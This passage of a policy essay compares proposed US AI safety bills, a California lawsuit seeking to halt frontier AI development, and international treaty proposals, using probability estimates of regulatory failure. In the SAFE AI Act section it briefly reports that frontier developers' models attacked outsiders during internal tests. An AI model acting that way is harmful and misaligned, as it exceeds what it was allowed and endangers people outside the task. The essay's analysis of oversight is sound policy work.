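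Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. If the regulator is slow or undecided, a developer that needs a licence has to wait. If the regulator only has a power to block, the developer can release the model unless an official intervenes, and that official will have to justify disappointing the company and its customers. Licensing is clearly safer for acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights, but it could cause long delays to small updates of hosted models for little benefit.

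The model of the unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of how much a licence could help. With five developers who can each act alone, the harmful act in the earlier examples goes ahead 58 percent of the time. If a regulator must also approve it, and its judgement is independent of the developers' and as good as any one of theirs, the figure falls to about 9 percent (0.58 × 0.16). However, the regulator would also wrongly stop an act as beneficial as this one is harmful 16 percent of the time. The licence would help less if the regulator relied on the developers' tests, because it would share their mistakes. This is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's evaluators, who would do their own testing.

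Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, though it would not require a licence. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, which matters because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have attacked outsiders during internal tests. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a specified amount of human oversight, which could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. None of the state laws comes close to this. Rep. Sara Jacobs says in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that Americans' safety should never depend on "a company's promise".

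The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is delay. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. In the last 18 months, open models have gone from trailing the frontier to alarming the developers at the frontier. A developer that disliked the coming rules would also have a strong reason to move quickly before they took effect.

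The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the version of July 2026, which applied above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and also had thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. It would have required developers to register and undergo audits. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter, that version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revised bill no longer overrides those laws, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. It has also lost its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, at least for now. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

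Other bills would regulate AI in very different ways. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises a Senate bill that would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without joining a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would have to take the test but would not have to pass it. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that would direct a federal agency to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. This would give the government information it needs but no new power to act on it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. None of the Senate's AI bills had a date for a vote when Stanciuc (2026) surveyed them in September in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

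### The suit to stop frontier development

Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for Congress. In September, Public Citizen, a consumer group, signed a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), that asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

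California lets a judge stop an "unfair" business practice even if no other statute forbids it, so the plaintiffs don't need a licensing law. Judges have sometimes decided what is unfair by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness. The leaders' statements also make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary.

Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. A risk of extinction alone doesn't meet that requirement, and if plaintiffs waited for the harm to occur, it would be too late to sue. The California Supreme Court made the requirement easier for organisations to meet in 2023, when it held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that a group can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a harmful practice. Public Citizen might meet that test if it can point to work other than preparing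 the lawsuit.

The companies' best defence is probably that the legislature has already dealt with the subject. It passed SB 53 on the assumption that developers would go on building frontier models, and the law specifies what they must publish when they do. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the same court held that judges may not use the unfair practices law to condemn what the legislature has permitted. It added that failing to prohibit something isn't the same as permitting it, so the outcome may depend on whether the judge reads SB 53 as permission to build these models.

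Judges are also reluctant to take over complicated economic policy. The judge in this case would have to define an advanced model, decide what research could continue, and supervise five very large companies for years. A halt would bind only those five, so developers in China could carry on. The plaintiffs object that a few people are deciding for humanity, yet they are asking one judge in San Francisco to do the same. They could answer that a court can lift a mistaken halt next year, but nobody can reverse the disaster they fear.

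### People outside the country that decides

If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, an American official would decide whether to release a model that might endanger everyone. That official would answer to a government that most of the world's people can't vote for.

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on activities, such as operating factories and dams, that risk serious physical harm across a border. Under these articles, a state should require prior authorisation for such an activity, notify the countries likely to be affected, and consult them. If they can't agree, the state may still go ahead, so long as it takes their interests into account. The articles aren't a binding treaty, and lawyers could argue about whether a computer program does harm through its "physical consequences".

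Even a binding duty to consult may achieve little once somebody has acted. Uruguay authorised a large pulp mill on a river it shares with Argentina without giving the notice their treaty required. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult, but refused to order the mill dismantled.

National licences also let developers look for a more permissive regulator. Suppose five countries each have a regulator like the one in the example above, and a developer can work in any country whose regulator approves. The chance that at least one regulator wrongly approves the harmful act is 58 percent, so the chance that it goes ahead is 0.58 × 0.58, or about 34 percent, compared with 9 percent under a single regulator. Preventive, the embryo-editing company, reportedly searched for a permissive country. Moving hundreds of thousands of chips is harder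 than moving a clinic, but a developer can easily publish weights from abroad.

The existing treaty on AI doesn't close this gap. The Council of Europe opened a convention for signature in September 2024 that commits its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It requires no permission for a new model, and it largely exempts research on systems that aren't yet in use. People who want a stronger treaty have proposed quite different ones:

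- Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict deployment.
- Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an organisation that certifies countries instead of companies. Members would refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or sell them chips.
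- Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would jointly oversee any training above a threshold and could pause it if the risk was unacceptable.
- Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a halt led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and put any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips under monitoring.

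Certification most directly discourages developers from seeking out a permissive country, because a developer that moved to one would lose its customers and its chip supply. It works only if the large markets and the chipmakers all take part, and the United States and China would each have to accept an outsider's verdict on their own regulators.

The usual objection to all these treaties is that somebody will cheat. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much power as a city, so a frontier project would be hard to hide for now. Smaller quantities of chips are harder to find. In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and according to Hashim and colleagues he said he had been unaware of it. International inspectors will lose track of chips too if the manufacturer can.

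Better methods also let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power each year, so a fixed limit on computing power gradually stops working. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into such methods as well. This makes the treaty more likely to hold, but it also means policing what scientists may study. The limit is also below the computing power OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4 in 2022. People who put the danger at 20 percent could find these restrictions reasonable, but the treaty also needs signatures from the governments of people who put it at 0.4 percent and will see an enormous sacrifice.

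A treaty could also exclude the people it is supposed to protect. If the United States and China agreed on a halt, people in poorer countries would lose the benefits of better models without being asked, though their governments could at least argue for lifting the halt. The international network of safety institutes, which might supervise the conditional treaty, started in 2024 with ten members. China wasn't one of them, and Kenya was the only member from Africa.
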